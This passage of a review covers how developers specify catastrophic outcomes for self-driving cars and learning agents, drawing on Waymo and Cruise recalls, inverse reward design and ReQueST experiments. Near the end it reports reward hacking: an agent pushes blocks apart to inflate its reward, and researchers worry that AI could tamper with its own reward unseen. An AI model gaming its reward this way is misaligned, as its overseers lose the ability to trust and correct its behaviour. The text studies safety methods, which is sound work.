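The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. California banned Waymo from its freeways starting November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. As of late November, it was still working on a lasting fix.

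None of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision or injury, so a count of crashes would not include them. A reward that penalizes only collisions would not penalize them either. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the low crash rates it reports are not evidence about freeway closures.

### Rules that worked against each other or ended too soon

A recall in December 2025 concerned cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently recognized that they should stop, and the fault was in deciding when they could go. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features that Waymo designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which suggests that these features may have conflicted with the rule to wait.

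The fix may not have worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, and that most of the known violations happened after Waymo had installed it. The same article describes another recall, prompted by a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A car should keep obeying an instruction to stop even when it can no longer see the person who gave it. Waymo updated the software to respond better to such commands.

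Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, recalled 950 vehicles over a recovery behavior that engineers had specified themselves. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over out of traffic, as its developers had intended after a side impact, and dragged her about 20 feet. In the recall, Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

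## The same approach where catastrophe is harder to define

Crashes are easier to specify than many other catastrophes. Software can detect them with simple geometry, and nearly everyone agrees that they are bad. Simulators can produce them, developers can usually describe how a car should recover from a dangerous position, and minor crashes happen often enough for developers to measure whether a system is improving. Methods for adding knowledge of crashes by hand depend on these features, and each has exceptions even in driving.

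### What makes a crash easy to specify

A program can detect a collision by checking whether two outlines overlap. ChauffeurNet's losses, BC-SAC's reward and NAVSIM's scoring rules all check for overlap or measure the gap between outlines. But some dangerous behavior involves no overlap, such as driving between cones into an empty construction lane or passing a stopped school bus. To penalize these actions, developers have to describe lane closures and bus signals, and the car has to recognize them.

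People agree that crashing is worse than not crashing, but they may disagree about which of two crashes is worse. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the trolley problem to show how ordinary data can hide such a disagreement. A train is heading toward people on its track, and the conductor can divert it toward people on another. One conductor wants to harm as few people as possible, while another will never divert the train toward anyone. They act differently only when both tracks are occupied and more people are on the current one.

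Ordinary driving involves very few choices of this kind, so recordings of two careful drivers could look the same even if the drivers would choose differently in an emergency. Developers face a milder version of this problem whenever they rank hazards, as Waymo did when it prioritized construction zones over other freeway dangers.

Simulators can produce crashes because the physics of a car's motion is well understood. They reproduce people's reactions less reliably, especially in log replay. A policy also can't learn to avoid floodwater in a simulator unless the developers have modeled the water or trained the simulator on videos of floods.

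Recovery is easy to define for a car that has drifted half a meter, because it can return to the middle of its lane. Stopping is a reasonable fallback in many other situations, but it can be dangerous on a fast road. Once a crash is unavoidable, no recovery exists. After a crash, the right response can depend on details the car has detected incorrectly, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

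Developers can measure progress much sooner from minor crashes than from fatal ones. Showing that a fleet crashes no more often than the average US vehicle takes about 1.5 million kilometers without a police-reported crash, but almost 300 million without a fatal one. Using minor crashes as a guide assumes that whatever prevents them also prevents serious ones.

### What demonstrations leave undetermined

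Developers could try to infer what people want to avoid from how they drive, instead of specifying harms by hand. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by looking for a reward function under which the observed behavior is best. Many reward functions make the same behavior optimal, which Ng and Russell (2000) identified as a central difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes all behavior equally good. They suggest choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed behavior from the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, but it is only a convention for choosing a reward and doesn't show that the chosen one is right.

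In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which differences between rewards can't be determined from the data. They showed precisely how little demonstrations constrain the rewards in states that an optimal demonstrator never visits. The main restriction is that entering those states can't score better than what the demonstrator did.

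For example, suppose a driver at a fork always takes the dry road home, which is worth 10 points, and never the flooded one. The demonstrations establish only that the flooded road is worth less than 10 points, so its value could be 9 or −1,000,000. While the dry road is open, the difference has no effect, because the car will take the dry road either way. But if a fallen tree blocks the dry road and waiting is worth 0, a car that learned the value −1,000,000 will wait, while one that learned the value 9 will drive into the water.

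Skalse and colleagues conclude that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. This is usually true when the goal is to find the best policy for the environment in which people gave the demonstrations. But they note that real training may not find the best policy, so how a reward ranks imperfect policies can also matter. Distribution shift makes this ambiguity a problem for driving.

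A learned reward can be wrong in a new environment even in familiar states. Suppose hard braking on a dry road prevents a crash 99 percent of the time, and a crash is worth −1,000 points. Braking is then worth −10 on average. A reward that gives −10 for braking, whether or not the car crashes, has the same average and fits the same demonstrations. But on an icy road where braking fails half the time, the correct value is −500, and the other reward still gives −10. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward learned this way could give the action any value. Their proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.

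Real drivers make mistakes, which could in principle show how bad different outcomes are. A common model assumes that the probability of choosing an action falls exponentially with the reward lost by choosing it. With unlimited data from such a driver, how often the driver made each bad choice would show how bad that choice was, apart from a few ambiguities like the one in the braking example.

But the amount of data required is enormous. If each lost point makes an action ten times less likely, a driver will choose an action 10 points worse about once in 10 billion choices, or once in 317 years at one choice per second. An action 1,000 points worse will never appear in practice.

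In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extended the results on ambiguity to continuous quantities such as position and steering angle. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they also proved that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their measure counts an error in any combination of weights according to how strongly that combination affects the fit to the data. A weight on collisions would hardly affect the fit to crash-free driving, so it could be badly wrong even when the measured error was small.

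Other kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that demonstrations by people who follow a particular model of noisy choice can determine the reward up to a constant, if the environments differ sufficiently. For driving, people would presumably have to face choices between different levels of crash risk in those environments.

Asking people to compare outcomes can also help, though this depends on how well they judge small risks. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free rankings of outcomes that are sure to happen give only their order, while choices between gambles also show how much better or worse one outcome is than another. If someone is indifferent between a certain one-hour delay and a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, the crash is a million times as bad as the delay.

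### Whether a short list of disasters is enough

Some researchers think the missing values are a modest obstacle, because developers can write down that a few outcomes are terrible. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) say this approach works well for simple systems, where only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. A robot helicopter, for example, can override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground.

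SafetyNet's checks apply the same idea to cars, and Bajgar and Horenovsky propose a version for AI in general. They point out that people disagree widely about values, so binding regulation has to specify which values AI must respect. They suggest starting from negative human rights, such as the right not to be killed. People who disagree about what makes a good life can still agree on many of these rights.

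Coarse knowledge is often enough when a disaster is easy to avoid, as when a car can steer around a parked van. But a list of prohibited outcomes doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, or what to do when every available action leads to something on the list.

Other researchers doubt that designers can make the list. Amodei and colleagues argue that a system running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail in too many ways for anyone to write a rule against each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for methods that don't require designers to anticipate all misbehavior. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues say in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) that writing constraints as code can be difficult or impossible for many real tasks.

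Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that learns to use harsh materials on factory floors and then uses them in an office. The designers may not have thought of this, but anyone would recognize the damage afterward. They also describe a system that overloads a power grid because it is wrongly confident that a region needs more electricity. A penalty for overloading the grid would not prevent this, because the system doesn't expect an overload. Rahtz and colleagues raise a third possibility, which is harm that people can't recognize even when they see the behavior that causes it.

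The record on public roads gives each side some support. Waymo's recalls show that an experienced developer can overlook important situations or handle them badly, even in a field as well studied as driving. But recognizing that the cars should stay out of construction zones didn't require a new theory of human values. Adding a rule after the first incident is reasonable if that incident does little damage, but not if it could be catastrophic.

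### Inverse reward design and the lava example

Inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of the intended one, can help a robot avoid a danger that its designer forgot to penalize. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(βV),

where V is the average intended reward that the robot would earn in the training environment by following the written reward. A larger β means that the designer is better at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate intended reward.

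They tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid of terrain to reach a target. In one version, the designer gives 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test map also has lava, which the designer never considered, on 5 percent of its squares.

In the simplified calculation below, the direct path crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and the detour crosses three squares of dirt and three of grass. The written reward gives lava 0 points, and the method considers two other possible values for lava.

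| Points for lava | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 0, as written | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If a robot follows the written reward literally, it takes the direct path. But the training map has no lava, so all three candidates lead to the same behavior there, and the written reward is equally good evidence for each. If they were equally likely at the start, they remain so.

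The direct path still averages 1.3 points across the three candidates, so a robot that maximizes its average score would also cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the best worst case, which is the detour. The detour scores at least 0.7, while the direct path could score as low as 0.3.

The result depends on which candidates the designer includes. If the lowest value for lava were −0.5, the direct path would score at least 0.8, and the robot would cross. If the set of candidates is unlimited, worst-case planning may give no reason to prefer one policy over another. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which every policy's worst case is unboundedly bad under rewards that fit the demonstrations. The designer still has to decide how bad an unfamiliar state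 might be, which is a less precise version of choosing a crash penalty.

In the experiments, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward. The method also helped when two sensors disagreed. When one sensor registered lava as the target and the other as grass, the robot went to a target that both recognized.

In a harder test, the robot received 50 measurements of each square and no direct indication of the terrain type. The method still worked well when the designer's reward used the measurements directly, but it did worse when the reward used the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target. The classifier had to put lava in one of these categories, and it sometimes labeled lava as target. A car could have the same problem if its perception system labels an unfamiliar hazard as something ordinary.

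Worst-case planning also requires a reference point, because a reward is only good or bad compared with something else. If the reference is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot will tend to stay where it is. In these tests, the best reference was the average terrain along the robot's paths in training. A car's developers would have to choose the reference carefully, since staying still can be dangerous on a freeway.

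The designer still has to supply a suitable set of candidate rewards, measurements that distinguish dangerous terrain, and a realistic model of designers' mistakes. The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who suggest that the robot could ask the designer about such cases. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a version that asks the designer questions, but it too starts from a prior probability for each candidate reward.

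### Asking people about imagined danger

ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization," asks people to judge dangerous behavior before a system has a chance to try it. Reddy and colleagues designed it to work as follows:

1. Train a model of the environment on recorded behavior, so that it can generate imagined behavior.
2. Generate examples that would be useful to ask about, and have a person label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
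3. Train several neural networks to predict the labels, and repeat step 2 until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
4. Deploy an agent that plans its actions using the predicted rewards.

The method generates four kinds of example. The first two are behavior on which the networks' reward predictions differ most and behavior least like earlier examples. The third is the behavior with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal bad behavior that the networks wrongly score highly. The fourth is the behavior with the lowest predicted reward, which adds unsafe states that recordings seldom contain.

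A setting controls how realistic the examples have to be. Very realistic examples may never show an unfamiliar danger, but people can find very unrealistic ones impossible to interpret.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that labeled behavior according to a known reward. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in a square area without entering a trap. It trained in the corner far from the trap, then started in the opposite corner, near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods requested labels only for states the agent reached during training. They recognized none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

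The test strongly favored ReQueST because its questions could place the agent anywhere in the square. The researchers describe this part of the setup as a sanity check. When they tested the agents from the original training corner, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

A racing game was a harder test because ReQueST had to learn a model of the game's images. ReQueST again did better than the alternatives. Leaving out the examples with the lowest predicted reward hurt performance most, which suggests that deliberately synthesizing examples of failure was useful.

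The users' labels identified unsafe states but didn't specify how bad they were, so Reddy and colleagues set those values themselves. In the navigation test, an unsafe step lost 10 points and a good one earned 1. In the racing game, an unsafe step lost only 1 point and a good one earned 10, because they didn't want the car to be too cautious. A car could therefore spend nine steps off the road for each new section it reached and still gain a point.

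### A test with real people in three dimensions

Rahtz and colleagues tried ReQueST with human contractors in a simulated 3D arena. The agent had to collect up to three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and the researchers used recordings of their exploration to train the model of the environment.

Contractors then spent 10 hours judging imagined behavior. They watched short clips and drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. One person did this in the first round and one in the second.

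ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, whose agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. All the falls in ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes. Its agent collected two apples on average, compared with three for ordinary reinforcement learning and one for random movement. The ordinary agent lost 1 point for each fall, and when the penalty was raised to 5 or 10, training failed to settle on a good policy.

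When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the new agent was about as safe. It learned to avoid falls even though the environment model was trained without any, because the remaining recordings included positions near the edge, which the contractors marked as bad. Crash-free driving records could be useful in the same way if they contained enough close calls for people to judge.

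A second test involved a less obvious danger. The arena contained two blocks, and the distance between them determined an ordinary learning agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward, and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent touched the blocks less often and was the only one that could do the task.

However, the researchers had told the contractors to give low scores near the edge and near the blocks. The tests therefore show that people can teach an agent about dangers the designers already know, but not that people would notice a danger nobody had mentioned.

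Rahtz and colleagues also had to add a reward by hand. The contractors gave higher scores as the agent got closer to an apple, so the best strategy would have been to stand next to one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, which usually meant that the agent had eaten an apple. The contractors could deduct at most 1 point per step, so the size of this bonus helped determine how much danger the agent would accept for an apple.

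ReQueST also works best when danger has warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the robot lets go. They suggest that practice with plastic cups might help, if the environment model generalizes from plastic to porcelain.

People also have to be able to recognize the harm. Reddy and colleagues doubt that a person could always judge an agent that manages public transit or chooses a long sequence of drug treatments, where decisions may have distant effects. Rahtz and colleagues worry that future AI systems could interfere with their own rewards in ways people wouldn't notice. Both groups suggest combining ReQueST with methods that help people evaluate complex behavior, but neither tested this.
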